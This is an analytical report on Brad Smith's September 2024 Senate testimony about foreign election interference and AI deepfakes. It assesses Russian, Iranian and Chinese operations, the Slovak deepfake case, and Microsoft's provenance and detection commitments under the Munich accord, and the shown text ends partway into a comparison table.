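# Brad Smith's September 2024 Senate testimony on AI deepfakes and foreign election interference

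## The hearing, its participants and its setting

On 18 September 2024 Brad Smith, the vice chair and president of Microsoft, testified to the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence about attempts by foreign governments to influence that year's presidential election. The vote, between Vice President Kamala Harris and former President Donald Trump, was 48 days away. Smith described Russian, Iranian and Chinese operations that Microsoft's analysts had been following, reported on the company's work against deepfakes (audio, video or images made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not), and asked Congress to pass three laws. Most of the operations he listed involved performers in front of a camera, copied web pages or hacked email accounts, and he did not describe them as AI-made. In his written statement, *Securing US Elections from Nation-State Adversaries*,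 Smith (2024) called AI "less impactful than many had feared" up to that point.

The hearing's formal title was "Foreign Threats to Elections in 2024: Roles and Responsibilities of U.S. Technology Providers". According to the official transcript, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2025), it ran for two hours in the Hart Senate Office Building in Washington. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, chaired the hearing. Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, was vice chairman, and eleven other senators attended. Smith testified alongside Kent Walker, president of global affairs and chief legal officer at Alphabet, which owns Google and YouTube, and Nick Clegg, president of global affairs at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

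X, formerly Twitter, sent no witness. Warner's office said the company had "declined to send an appropriate witness", according to NBC Philadelphia's *Elon Musk's X 'declined to send an appropriate witness' to Senate hearing*. X replied that its invited witness, head of global affairs Nick Pickles, had resigned on 6 September. Warner's office answered that X would not provide a replacement. The two accounts do not really conflict, since Pickles's resignation does not explain why the company sent no one else. X's absence mattered for the evidence because some of the Russian material under discussion had spread on X, and none of the witnesses had the company's figures.

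### Why the committee called the hearing

The committee had been working on this subject for seven years. Its investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election produced a volume on social media in October 2019. According to the committee's *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia's Use of Social Media* (2019), the Kremlin-backed Internet Research Agency had tried, at the Kremlin's direction, to hurt Hillary Clinton's chances and help Donald Trump. Most of its operations, though, exploited existing quarrels over race, immigration and gun rights, and it targeted African Americans more than any other group. Its activity rose after election day, by 238 percent on Instagram and 84 percent on YouTube. The committee recommended that companies share more information with one another and with the government, and that Congress consider a law showing Americans who was behind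 online political advertisements.

Warner told the 2024 hearing that he hoped it would serve as a "status check" on those recommendations. The committee had already questioned the government's side before it heard from the companies in September. On 15 May, the Director of National Intelligence, Avril Haines, testified on foreign threats to the election (Haines, 2024, *DNI Haines Opening Statement as Delivered to the SSCI*).

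On 4 September, two weeks before the hearing, the Justice Department announced that it had seized 32 internet domains. It said Russian companies had used them to spread propaganda under the direction of the Russian Presidential Administration. The campaign is known as Doppelganger, and images of its fake Fox News and Washington Post pages were displayed in the hearing room. In the same round of actions, the Treasury sanctioned ten people and two organisations, and prosecutors unsealed charges against two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster formerly called Russia Today.

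The Record's *'Iran vs. Trump, and Russia vs. Harris'* (2024) reported that the Justice Department's revelations prompted the hearing, but this is probably only part of the explanation. X's account implies that the committee invited Pickles before he resigned on 6 September. If so, the invitation came at most two days after the revelations. Warner also gave broader reasons in his opening statement, arguing that foreign governments now knew interference campaigns were cheap and effective, that their tools had improved, that Americans had lost trust in their institutions, and that lawsuits had discouraged official information-sharing and academic research.

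Warner also wanted to put pressure on the companies, though Smith was not the main target. In an interview with The Record that week, *Sen. Mark Warner hopes 'a little bit of name-and-shame'* (2024), he complained that they had dropped much of their self-policing and hoped that some "name-and-shame" would make them "up their game". He named X, Meta and Google, but not Microsoft. Senator Amy Klobuchar's office published a letter on election disinformation that she and Warner sent to Meta, X, Alphabet, Twitch and Discord, but not to Microsoft. At the hearing, Warner thanked Microsoft for publishing what it knew about Russian activity.

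Late on Monday 16 September, two days before the hearing, Meta announced a worldwide ban on RT, its sister organisation Rossiya Segodnya and related outlets, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta bans Russia state media outlets over "foreign interference"*. Warner told Clegg he hoped the committee's interest had helped. But the United States had imposed new sanctions on RT only days earlier, and Clegg cited an interview in which RT's editor-in-chief had spoken of running "guerrilla projects" in the United States. The timing fits all three explanations, so the ban is weak evidence that public pressure influenced Meta.

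Microsoft, too, published on the eve of the hearing, releasing a report by the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), the source of most of Smith's claims about foreign operations. The report was the fourth in a series on the election, with a fifth due in October, so MTAC could have been following its ordinary schedule.

### The terms

An influence operation is a campaign, here by a foreign state, to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. The RT case is an example. Prosecutors allege in the Justice Department's *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company* that RT secretly sent about $9.7 million to a video company in Tennessee, close to 90 percent of the company's bank deposits. The money came through shell firms in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius, and the note on one transfer described it as payment for an iPhone. Walker (2024), in *Written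 Testimony of Kent Walker*, identified the recipient as Tenet Media. Its nearly 2,000 videos were real commentary by real people, but viewers did not know who had paid for them.

In a deepfake, the recording itself is deceptive. Smith told the senators that Microsoft had that morning seen a Russian group post an AI-enhanced video that made Harris appear to say things at a rally that she never said.

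In a staged video, actors perform a fake scene that somebody presents as real. It can look much like a deepfake to a viewer, but it needs no AI. Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024), the MTAC report of 17 September, describes one in which an actor falsely claimed that Harris had paralysed a girl in a hit-and-run accident in 2011. The group responsible circulated the video through a fake local San Francisco news website that it had set up only days before.

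That website was entirely made up, whereas a spoofed site copies the look of a real outlet under a slightly different address. The Doppelganger operators, for example, registered washingtonpost.pm to imitate washingtonpost.com. Such a page can look right except for the last few letters of its address, and Warner doubted that even a fairly sophisticated reader would check them.

Attribution means establishing who is behind an operation or a piece of content. The FBI traced the Doppelganger domains to three Russian companies and, above them, to a named official in the Presidential Administration. Its affidavit draws on the organisers' own meeting notes and project proposals, which are much better evidence than outside analysts usually have.

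Only the deepfake involves AI by definition, but speakers did not always distinguish the categories. When Warner showed the spoofed pages, he granted that they "may not be what we thought of as AI" and then described them as "kind of AI techniques". Clegg said that Russia habitually generated "AI stories resembling real media". Anyone can copy a newspaper's layout and register a lookalike address without AI. The same operation can still use AI elsewhere, and the Justice Department said that Doppelganger's operators had used it to make some of their paid advertisements.

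### What Smith wrote and what he said

Smith's testimony consists of a ten-page written statement, an oral statement of about 600 words, and his answers to questions. The written statement covers Iran, Russia and China in turn. It then describes Microsoft's measures under the Munich accord (a voluntary agreement between technology companies on AI and elections, launched in February 2024) and the company's security services for campaigns and election offices, and ends with the three requests to Congress.

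Smith's written and spoken testimony both start from the principles of free expression, which he told the senators "needs to be our North Star", and the defence of American voters against foreign states. In writing he called the danger "foreign nation-state cyber interference", while aloud he spoke of foreign states "seeking to deceive the American public". The spoken wording better fits what he went on to describe, since a staged video is a deception but hardly a cyberattack. The two principles are compatible because the second is limited to foreign states. A company that acts only against hidden foreign states can say that it leaves Americans' own speech alone, at least until a foreign state starts repeating what Americans already think, which was Rubio's worry.

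Smith then gave technology companies three roles, a part of his testimony that appears only in the oral statement. He said they should stop foreign states from exploiting American products and platforms by building guardrails into AI tools and by finding and dealing with deceptive content. They should also protect candidates, campaign staff and election officials, including those at the county level, with technology, training and quick help. The third role, which he thought was "quite possibly the most important", was to prepare the public by encouraging voters to check and recheck what they see before they vote. He expected the worst moment to come 48 hours before the election, based on Slovakia's 2023 election.

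Smith's spoken opening made AI seem more central to his case than it was in his written testimony. He did not repeat his written judgement that AI had so far mattered less than people feared. He mentioned AI only under the first role, where he twice put "especially" in front of AI-generated content. Walker, however, told the senators that AI had not yet brought "a sea change", and Warner and Clegg made similar remarks.

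### Microsoft's position

Microsoft testified as an investigator, a maker of AI tools and a supplier of security, and each role affects how much its evidence can be trusted.

MTAC employs dozens of people who, as Smith described it, detect, assess and disrupt influence threats to Microsoft, its customers and democracies. Some of what they know comes from Microsoft's own systems. For example, Microsoft's *Russian election interference efforts focus on the Harris-Walz campaign* (2024) reports that the company suspended more than 20 email accounts created by ANO Dialog, one of the Russian organisations behind Doppelganger. Smith also described a phishing email that Microsoft's products blocked on its way to a presidential campaign. The claims based on Microsoft's own systems are the strongest in the testimony, and they mostly concern hacking.

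The evidence on how far false videos spread is weaker. Microsoft runs no large social network apart from LinkedIn, and Smith acknowledged the difference when a senator asked how each company would treat a deepfake just before the vote: "We don't have the same issue in terms of a consumer platform." The videos he described spread on X, Telegram and other companies' services, where Microsoft could read the public counters but could not see who was watching or from which country. Smith wrote that the original hit-and-run video had "reportedly" passed two million views in a week, citing a news story in a footnote. Even a correct count of impressions, the number of times a post appears on a screen, does not measure how many people believed it.

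Meta and Alphabet hold large amounts of data on how accounts behave on their networks, and Walker could state that Google had closed more than 11,000 YouTube channels tied to Russian influence operations in 2024. Warner therefore pressed Clegg and Walker, rather than Smith, on how many Americans had seen the fake pages. Smith could not have answered that question from Microsoft's own data, except perhaps for LinkedIn.

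Microsoft had a financial interest in how legislators saw these issues. It sells products that can make realistic images; Smith listed Bing Image Creator, Microsoft Designer, Copilot and the image tools it offers businesses through its Azure cloud. A company that sells such products benefits if legislators conclude that AI has done little harm so far. Microsoft also has reason to want foreign hackers taken seriously. Its AccountGuard service, which warns campaigns and other likely targets about attacks by foreign states, is free, but Microsoft offers it to customers of its cloud email. The service covered 5.4 million mailboxes. Since 2018 the company had also helped more than half of the states review their election computer systems.

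These interests conflict, and neither shows that Smith was wrong, but they affect how much weight to give those who agreed with him. Walker and Clegg's agreement about AI adds little support because Google and Meta build AI too. Warner's agreement is stronger support because he had publicly said he expected AI to disrupt elections in Europe that year, then admitted that it had not happened on the scale he feared. He was, however, relying in part on what the companies had told him.

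Small differences in wording matter in attribution. Microsoft's post the day before the hearing introduced Storm-1516, its name for the group behind the hit-and-run video, as one that "news reports" had identified as a Kremlin-aligned troll farm. Smith's written statement the next day called the group "Russia-affiliated" and did not mention the press. MTAC also saw several Russian groups turn on Harris at about the same time and inferred that the order came from the top of the Kremlin. That inference is reasonable given the timing and shared themes, and Microsoft labeled it as an assessment, but it is much less secure than the case against Doppelganger, where investigators had the planning documents.

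## What Smith said Russia, Iran and China were doing, and how much of it used AI

Smith told the senators that the race had become "an election of Iran versus Trump and Russia versus Harris". He wrote that China was collecting intelligence and stoking discord without a clear favourite. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, agreed about Russia and Iran in its *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024), and judged that China was not trying to influence the presidential race. ODNI's assessment supported the broad picture, but many of the details came only from Microsoft, and they vary a good deal in quality.

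Microsoft gives code names to the groups it follows. Names ending in "Sandstorm" refer to Iranian hackers, and names ending in "Flood" refer to influence operations from any country. "Storm" followed by a number refers to a group that Microsoft has not fully identified.

### Iran

Smith's firmest claims were about hacking. He said that in June 2024 Mint Sandstorm, a group within Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), broke into a personal account linked to an American political operative. The hackers used it to send a presidential campaign staffer a spear-phishing email (one tailored to trick a particular person), presumably hoping the staffer would trust a familiar sender. Microsoft's products blocked the email, and the company warned the operative and the campaign. In August the same group broke into more personal accounts, those of people linked to a presidential candidate.

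Smith did not name the campaign or the candidate. On the day of the hearing, US agencies separately announced that Iranian hackers had sent material stolen from Trump's campaign to news organisations and to people then associated with President Biden's campaign. Nine days later, the Justice Department charged three IRGC hackers over the operation, according to Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024). Smith did not say that any of this hacking involved AI.

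Smith was more tentative about Iran's interest in swing states. Another IRGC group, Peach Sandstorm, had broken into a county government account in one of them using a password spray, which tries a few common passwords on many accounts. Smith conceded that Microsoft did not know whether the breach was related to the election. He was worried mainly because in 2020 Iranian operatives posing as the Proud Boys, a far-right American group, had emailed Florida residents telling them to "vote for Trump or else!"

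Smith said Iran was also running propaganda. A group called Sefid Flood, which impersonates activists, had been preparing since March, and covert websites and social media accounts were exploiting ethnic and religious divisions. He gave no audience figures for these efforts and did not mention AI, although Microsoft had written the day before that Iran's imposter American news sites used generative AI.

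### Russia

The largest audiences described in the testimony were for videos by Storm-1516, which other researchers call CopyCop, according to Fortune (2024). The group specialises in staged videos. In early May it circulated one that supposedly showed Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump. The video drew several million impressions, and some international news outlets reported that it really came from Ukraine. In late August the group circulated a video of a fake assault by Harris supporters on a Trump supporter, which drew at least five million impressions. Fortune describes two Black men beating a bloodied white woman, and Microsoft thought the group meant to stir racial tension. The hit-and-run hoax followed in September.

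Microsoft later described most of Storm-1516's work as scripted and unconvincing, and said the group's skill lay in the supporting material it builds around a story. On 25 September, for example, the group released an interview with a man dressed as a park ranger who claimed that Harris had killed an endangered rhinoceros in Zambia. The video appeared on a YouTube channel created for that purpose. Websites connected to the group repeated the story, and an RT correspondent then linked to one of them. Someone checking the story would have found several pages that agreed with one another.

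Smith described Volga Flood, better known as Rybar, as a business with dozens of employees and separate teams for video, illustration, mapping and foreign languages, though it presents itself as an anonymous military blogger. Its staff ran accounts called "TexasvsUSA", which posed as local activists, posted about the southern border and called for violence. In September they added two deceptively edited videos of Harris. Smith did not say how many people saw the posts or videos.

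Storm-1679 makes videos that imitate news services and intelligence agencies, including the CIA. It had targeted the Paris Olympics for months before it turned to Harris. One video, which showed a fake billboard in New York, passed 100,000 views on X within four hours. By October the group had moved its distribution from Russian-language Telegram channels to X, where it got more engagement.

Smith relied heavily on the Justice Department's disclosures to describe Doppelganger, which Microsoft calls Ruza Flood. He added that the group had been trying to undermine American politics since March 2022. After its domains were seized, Microsoft saw its operators move their outlets to new addresses within days. Senator Jon Ossoff quoted planning documents that singled out swing states, including Georgia, and Warner said the operators had also targeted Jewish and Latino Americans. Clegg told the committee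 that Meta had blocked around 5,000 of the operation's accounts and pages in three months of 2024. Warner asked how many Americans had seen the spoofed sites but got no number, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's transcript.

Microsoft thought another kind of Russian group might be a more pressing threat than any of these. It was tracking nearly a dozen "cyber proxies", supposedly independent hackers who carry out simple attacks and then boast about them online. During the 2022 midterms, such groups disrupted Mississippi's election website. Voters who hear that an election site was hacked may doubt the count even if no votes were changed.

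### China

Chinese operators ran fake accounts posing as American voters, mostly conservatives with a few progressives, and sometimes as student protesters. The accounts frequently asked followers whether they agreed with a political position or liked a candidate. Smith suggested that the operators may have been trying to learn how Americans think about divisive subjects, or may just have wanted to build an audience. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because the operators also replied to comments, tagged politicians and set up groups for like-minded voters, which are common ways to gain followers.

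They had also given up the homemade infographics and memes that had mostly failed with American voters in the previous election cycle, and were cutting short clips from mainstream news instead. Some clips attacking the Biden administration got hundreds of thousands of views. After the first assassination attempt on Trump, one network, Storm-1852, published original videos within four to five hours. Smith also reported a July cyberattack on an organisation supporting the election, which investigators attributed to a Chinese state-affiliated group.

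Smith's statement did not cover races below the presidential level, although Warner and Senator Susan Collins raised them at the hearing. In October, Microsoft reported that Chinese accounts were attacking several Republicans in Congress, including Rubio, the committee's vice chairman. Their campaign against Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee got almost no response from real users.

### How much of it used AI

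Smith did not say in his written statement that any of the groups he named used AI, although some of them did. He wrote that Microsoft had detected "many such instances" of states misusing generative AI, but had seen no "impactful" use in the American campaign. Both can be true if the instances were small.

Five days after the hearing, ODNI gave a fuller account in its *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024). It said Russia had produced more AI content about the election than Iran or China, in text, images, audio and video, though not all of it had spread widely. Iran was using AI to write social media posts and fake news articles in English and Spanish. Pro-China accounts had used AI-generated newsreaders and profile pictures, but not in operations aimed at the outcome of any American election. An ODNI official called AI an "accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence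 tool" (Connecticut Public, 2024). This supports Smith's overall judgement, and ODNI, unlike Smith's employer Microsoft, does not sell AI products.

| Operation | Reach Microsoft reported | AI use, according to Smith | AI use, according to others or to Microsoft's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mint Sandstorm phishing (Iran) | Not applicable | Not mentioned | None reported |
| Fake American news sites (Iran) | None given | Not mentioned | Yes, according to Microsoft and ODNI |
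| Storm-1516 staged videos (Russia) | Over two million to at least five million for each of three videos | Not mentioned | ODNI confirmed that the hit-and-run video was staged |
| Volga Flood (Russia) | None given | Not mentioned | Microsoft called it a leading Russian user of AI to expand output |
| Storm-1679 (Russia) | Over 100,000 for one video in four hours | Not mentioned | None reported in Microsoft's autumn updates |
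| Doppelganger (Russia) | None given | Not mentioned | Some paid advertisements, according to the Justice Department |
| Fake voters (China) | Hundreds of thousands for some clips | Not mentioned | ODNI found AI profile pictures on other pro-China accounts |
| Harris rally video (Russia) | Tens of thousands | Yes, in oral testimony | Microsoft found AI-generated audio |

The Harris video that Microsoft had spotted on the morning of the hearing was the only current AI example Smith gave the senators, and he did not describe what she appeared to say. Microsoft's October report probably documents the same video, though Microsoft did not connect it to Smith's remark. In that video, Harris comments on the attempts on Trump's life in an AI-generated voice, saying he refused to "even die with dignity". The report dates the video only to mid-September, but it cites a post on X that, according to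 the time encoded in its ID number, went up at 6:39 a.m. Washington time on 18 September, eight hours before the hearing began.

The video received tens of thousands of views on X after an RT correspondent shared it on 23 September, while the hit-and-run hoax received millions. From this Microsoft concluded that cruder methods had "much more impact and reach" than AI. The comparison is fair on reach, but it covers only one unsuccessful deepfake and one of Storm-1516's successful hoaxes.

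A later case complicates this further. On 16 October, a video appeared on X in which a man accused Harris's running mate, Tim Walz, of sexual assault. It had nearly five million views in under 24 hours. Microsoft attributed it to Storm-1516 with moderate confidence, and ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) blamed Russian actors for false claims about Walz's earlier career. Both found signs of manipulation, but Microsoft noted that researchers disagreed about its type and extent. If the video was made with AI, then an AI fake matched the audience of the staged assault video within a day.

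None of these numbers measures impact. One person can generate several impressions, and others may come from people outside the United States, automated accounts or users sharing the clip to mock it. Even an American voter who believes the video may have decided how to vote months ago. Measuring persuasion would require comparing what similar people believed, or how they voted, with and without seeing the video, and Microsoft published no such comparison. High view counts therefore do not refute Senator Tom Cotton's objection that such material matters little. Nor is the Harris deepfake's low count proof that AI fakes are harmless, since a well-timed clip might need to reach only a few undecided voters in a close race.

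### The Slovak recording

Smith's main example of such a clip came from Slovakia. When Senator Angus King asked whether companies could tell when content was foreign, Smith answered "not always, but often, yes" and described the country's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023.

According to Smith, a Russian group released a deepfake audio recording two days before the vote. It purported to capture a journalist talking with the leader of a large pro-European party, and seemed to reveal a plot to buy votes and steal the election. The group posted it on Telegram through what Smith called the private account of a major official's spouse. The same day, a senior Russian official accused the United States of such a plot. Smith saw this as a plan with separate stages for making, distributing and amplifying the fake.

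The recording was a forgery that imitated Michal Šimečka, the leader of Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist, but it is unclear whether Russia made it. The Slovak journalist Karin Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, traced the clip to the Telegram channel of Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, who had forwarded it from a hidden account called "Gabika Ha". She could not establish who ran the account. Its name resembles that of Harabin's wife, Gabriela, and he had forwarded posts from it 27 times before, but when Kőváry Sólymos asked him whether it was his wife's, he hung up. The head of the Interior Ministry's centre for hybrid threats saw similarities between the clip and the Russian statement, but said his office could not yet prove a connection.

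The timing also fits Smith's version badly. According to a chronology by the International Press Institute (IPI), a press freedom organisation, Russian state media carried the statement by the Russian official, foreign intelligence chief Sergei Naryshkin, at 10:43 a.m. Slovak time. Harabin posted the clip at 12:05 p.m., so Naryshkin could hardly have been amplifying a recording that had already spread in public. He might have known it was coming, since the file dates from 10:04 that morning, and the close timing could suggest coordination. But Naryshkin accused Washington of using bribery and blackmail to help Progressive Slovakia win, whereas in the recording Šimečka talks about buying votes in Roma settlements and doesn't mention an American plot.

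Smith may have had better evidence, since his written statement lists Slovakia among the places where Microsoft had observed similar foreign activity. But he offered the committee no such evidence, and he stated as fact what Slovak investigators had been unable to establish. That made the Slovak case an awkward example for a question about whether companies can identify foreign content.

The recording may not have changed the result. Exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead, but Robert Fico's pro-Russian party won by about 23 percent to 18, and commentators soon called it the first election swung by deepfakes. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (de Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) argues that the exit polls probably missed Fico supporters who distrusted pollsters and refused to answer, so the apparent late swing may never have happened. Fico's message also suited many voters. Only 18 percent of Slovaks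 trusted their government, over half already believed false stories about election manipulation, and pro-Kremlin outlets had been at work since at least 2010.

Progressive Slovakia, the losing party, did not blame the recording either. Its vice-president, Tomáš Valášek, told The Times (*Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?*, 2023) that, by the party's own analysis, it had done better among undecided voters in the last days before the election. A Slovak fact-checker suggested in the same article that the clip might instead have brought the party's opponents out to vote. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, a paper drafted in early 2024, develops that idea and argues that the clip played a key role in Fico's win, but calls the analysis speculative because it lacked data.

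The recording may have had a small effect, but nobody has shown that it decided the election, and the audience figures are not enough to tell. A fact-checker for the news agency AFP counted more than 100,000 views, while an analyst told The Times that hundreds of thousands had heard the clip. De Nadal and Jančárik point out that private messaging hides much of the circulation, and that politicians who share a fake can make it more influential than its audience size suggests.

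### The last 48 hours

Smith concluded from Slovakia's experience that the "most perilous moment" in the American race would come 48 hours before the vote. This is sensible, since a late lie leaves little time for a reply. However, he did not mention that Slovakia was particularly vulnerable because its law, unlike American law, bars the media from covering the election in the final two days. The clip appeared just as this moratorium began.

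The fakes in the American election started well before the window Smith described. On 24 October, twelve days before the election, a video spread that appeared to show a man tearing up postal ballots for Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania (WHYY, *Russian actors made fake video depicting mail-in ballots for Trump being destroyed*, 2024). The county's election board and the local Republican Party both called it a fake that day. On 25 October, ODNI (2024), the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, attributed it to Russian actors.

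On 1 November the same agencies blamed Russia for two fake videos (ODNI, 2024). One purported to show Haitian immigrants voting illegally in several Georgia counties, and the other accused someone linked to the Democratic ticket of taking a bribe from an entertainer. On 4 November, the day before the vote, ODNI and its partners called Russia "the most active threat" (ODNI, 2024). They described a fake interview about ballot fraud in Arizona and an article alleging that officials across the swing states were planning to rig the count, and warned that such material could incite violence against election workers.

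Smith was right that Russia would be active at the end of the campaign, but the danger built up over weeks. Most of the late fakes attacked the voting process, unlike his Slovak example, which was a forged recording of a candidate. The agencies did not mention AI in any of their three statements. They wrote that Russian actors had "manufactured" the videos, a word that could describe footage staged with a hired performer as well as a deepfake.

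Trump, the candidate Moscow preferred, won the election, but his victory does not show that the videos worked, just as Fico's does not show that the Slovak recording did. Warner had expected the 48 hours after the polls closed to matter as much as the 48 hours before. The agencies shared some of that concern. In late October, ODNI forecast that foreign operations would continue until the inauguration and that some Russian ones would try to discredit democracy whoever won.

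## Microsoft's commitments under the Munich accord and what became of them

The Munich accord dealt only with AI-made media, so most of the foreign operations Smith described fell outside it. Smith still devoted more than two pages of his written statement to Microsoft's work under the accord. His claims about this work are easier to check than his claims about Russia because Microsoft also described the work to Warner and to outside researchers.

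### What the companies promised

The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) defines deceptive AI election content as "convincing AI-generated audio, video, and images" that fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other "key stakeholders", or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote.

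This definition doesn't mention text, so it doesn't cover AI-written news articles or chatbots' answers. It might not cover an AI-made video of a stranger tearing up ballots either, since the video shows no candidate or official and gives no false voting instructions. Several of the late Russian fakes in 2024 attacked the voting process in much this way. The signatories acknowledged that older kinds of manipulation, which they called "cheapfakes", could serve the same purposes, but their eight commitments did not cover them.

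The companies committed "through 2024" to developing provenance and detection technology, assessing their models for election risks, and trying to detect and deal with deceptive content on their platforms. They also agreed to share methods with one another, tell the public what they were doing, consult outside experts, and support public education.

Much of the accord's wording is noncommittal. Companies were "working toward" attaching machine-readable labels "as appropriate" and "exploring pathways" to share tools. A company that tried to detect fakes and found none would have met its commitment. The commitment to assess models is one of the plainest of the eight, which makes it important in judging Microsoft's record.

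The accord also excluded models intended mainly for sale to other businesses. Microsoft sells image generation this way through Azure, and its customers can use it to build products for the public. Smith wrote that images made through Azure's OpenAI service also carried provenance data, which was more than Microsoft had promised. But when Warner asked the signatories in May 2024 whether their licence terms required other companies to keep such data in products built on their tools, Microsoft did not answer that part of the question.

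### Marking what AI makes

Smith sorted Microsoft's measures under three headings. The main measure under the first, "Addressing Deepfake Creation", was Content Credentials, which are signed data about a file's origin. An image generator that supports them writes a record of what made the image and whether AI was involved. It adds a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the image, and signs the record with a secret key. Software that opens the file later can check who signed the record and recompute the hash to see whether the image has changed.

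Smith wrote that Microsoft had added Content Credentials to all images from its most popular consumer tools. He made no such claim about AI-generated audio or video.

A credential helps only if somebody reads it. LinkedIn had begun to label images that carried one, Microsoft was testing a display in Word, and anyone could check a file by uploading it to a public website called Content Integrity Check. Telegram users would see no credential unless Telegram chose to read the data. Credentials are also easy to lose, because a screenshot creates a new file without them and many platforms strip them from uploaded pictures. Since most genuine photographs have no credential either, viewers can infer almost nothing from its absence.

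Clegg conceded at the hearing that hostile states would not attach such marks to their fakes. Labelling at the source can still catch careless operators who use mainstream tools, as some hostile operators do. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that in October 2026 OpenAI stopped Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to try to place almost 100 fabricated news stories. Those stories were text, however, and an operative who makes an image can remove its credential in seconds.

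Credentials seem more promising for people who want to prove that their own material is real. Microsoft ran a pilot that let political campaigns, election authorities and some newsrooms sign their pictures and videos using a phone app from Truepic, another signatory. Smith told the senators that 4,000 images from the Republican convention carried credentials. If someone later altered one, the party could point to the signed original, though the altered copy could still circulate unmarked.

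A valid credential also does not prove that the events in a video are real. If Storm-1516 had filmed its hit-and-run hoax with a camera that signs its recordings, the credential would have correctly shown that the footage came from a camera, even though the speaker was an actor. Provenance data can expose an AI fake or a doctored recording, but it does little against staged videos, which reached the largest audiences of the examples in Smith's testimony.

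### Spotting and reporting fakes

The second heading, "Detecting and Responding to Deepfakes", covered media with no label. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab had built detection models trained on about 200,000 examples of real and AI-generated content. Such models learn the small traces that image generators leave, and they can miss the output of newer generators that leave different ones. Smith implicitly recognised this when he wrote that the lab kept adding samples from the latest technology. He did not say how often the models missed a fake or flagged a genuine picture.

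He also listed models for images and video but none for audio. The Slovak recording he used as his main warning was audio, and the AI-generated part of the Harris rally video that Microsoft probably had in mind on the morning of the hearing was her voice. Adobe, another signatory, told Warner that it did not think detection tools were accurate enough yet, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University that reviewed the companies' replies.

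Microsoft lent its classifiers, data and staff to TrueMedia, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni. TrueMedia offered governments, journalists and civil society groups free tools for checking suspicious media. This collaboration was probably the part of Microsoft's detection work most useful to outsiders. On 7 January 2025, TrueMedia announced that it would shut its detector and release the technology openly, and it ceased operations a week later (Brennan Center, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI*, 2025).

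Candidates could report deepfakes of themselves on a dedicated page at any hour. In its reply to Warner, Microsoft added that ordinary users could report AI fakes about how, when or where to vote. The page covered only Microsoft's own services, and the Russian videos in Smith's testimony mostly spread elsewhere, so a campaign that found one on X had to ask X to remove it.

Warner wanted the companies to go further and asked whether they would join a common database of harmful AI content. Microsoft pointed to existing schemes in which companies exchange digital fingerprints of child abuse images and terrorist material, but did not commit to a new one. It reasonably explained that those schemes work because members agree on what counts as a violation, whereas companies may disagree about a manipulated political video. But this left the companies without a shared way to recognise a known election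 fake when it moved between platforms. Warner said in August that he was "deeply concerned" about the lack of such arrangements, according to his office's *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024). He also complained that few companies gave people clear ways to report impersonation, a criticism that applies less to Microsoft.

### Training and public campaigns

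Smith gave the most figures under his third heading, "Transparency and Resilience". He said Microsoft had held more than 150 training sessions for over 4,700 political participants in 23 countries, including sessions at both American party conventions. Its awareness campaigns outside the United States had reached "more than 350 million people" and produced almost three million engagements, which usually means clicks, likes and shares.

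Some of these numbers are doubtful. The campaigns ran in the European Union and the United Kingdom, which together have a little over 500 million inhabitants, so Smith's figure of 350 million people would mean that Microsoft had reached about two thirds of them. The Brennan Center, in its notes on a progress update that Microsoft gave for the accord's website, recorded the figure as 350 million impressions, which is much more believable because one person can account for many impressions.

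The training figures are also hard to reconcile. In January 2025 Matthew Masterson (2025), Microsoft's director of information integrity, emailed the Brennan Center that the company had trained "over three thousand participants" in total, fewer than Smith had reported four months earlier. The two men may have counted different programmes.

The American campaign, called "Check, Recheck, Vote", had only just begun when Smith testified. It had reached over six million people and drawn over 30,000 engagements, so at most about 0.5 percent of the people it reached had engaged with it. Neither number measures whether the campaign made people harder to deceive. To find out, Microsoft would have had to test whether people who had seen the campaign were better at telling real recordings from fake ones than similar people who had not. Including real recordings would show whether the campaign had simply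 taught people to distrust everything.

Masterson later reported more than 30 million American impressions and 20,000 visits to official election websites. The visits are better evidence because people did something useful, though there was only about one visit for every 1,500 impressions.

Microsoft and OpenAI also paid for education through a $2 million fund. According to Masterson, one grant helped a programme run by AARP, an American organisation for older people, to train 93 partner organisations. Another helped International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, to train election authorities from 26 countries. These programmes reached far fewer people than the advertisements, but a course for election officials plausibly has more effect on each participant.

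### The eight commitments compared

Smith's testimony touches on all of the eight commitments except the second, on assessing models for election risk. He wrote of "robust frameworks" and proactive measures, but he named no test of whether Bing Image Creator, Copilot or any other tool would produce a deepfake of a candidate.

In its letter to Warner, Microsoft wrote that it prohibited deceptive AI election content and had built guardrails to limit the misuse of its products against candidates. It may well have assessed its models, since engineers can hardly build guardrails without some testing, but it gave no method or results. Other signatories reported theirs. Anthropic, for example, published its method for testing election risks.

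The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (February 2025) scored all 27 signatories. Its researchers read up to three reports from each company: the reply to Warner, a September 2024 update for the accord's website, and an answer to the Brennan Center's request that December. They rated each report on each commitment, then kept the company's best rating.

| Commitment | What Smith reported | Brennan Center's rating of Microsoft |
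|---|---|---|
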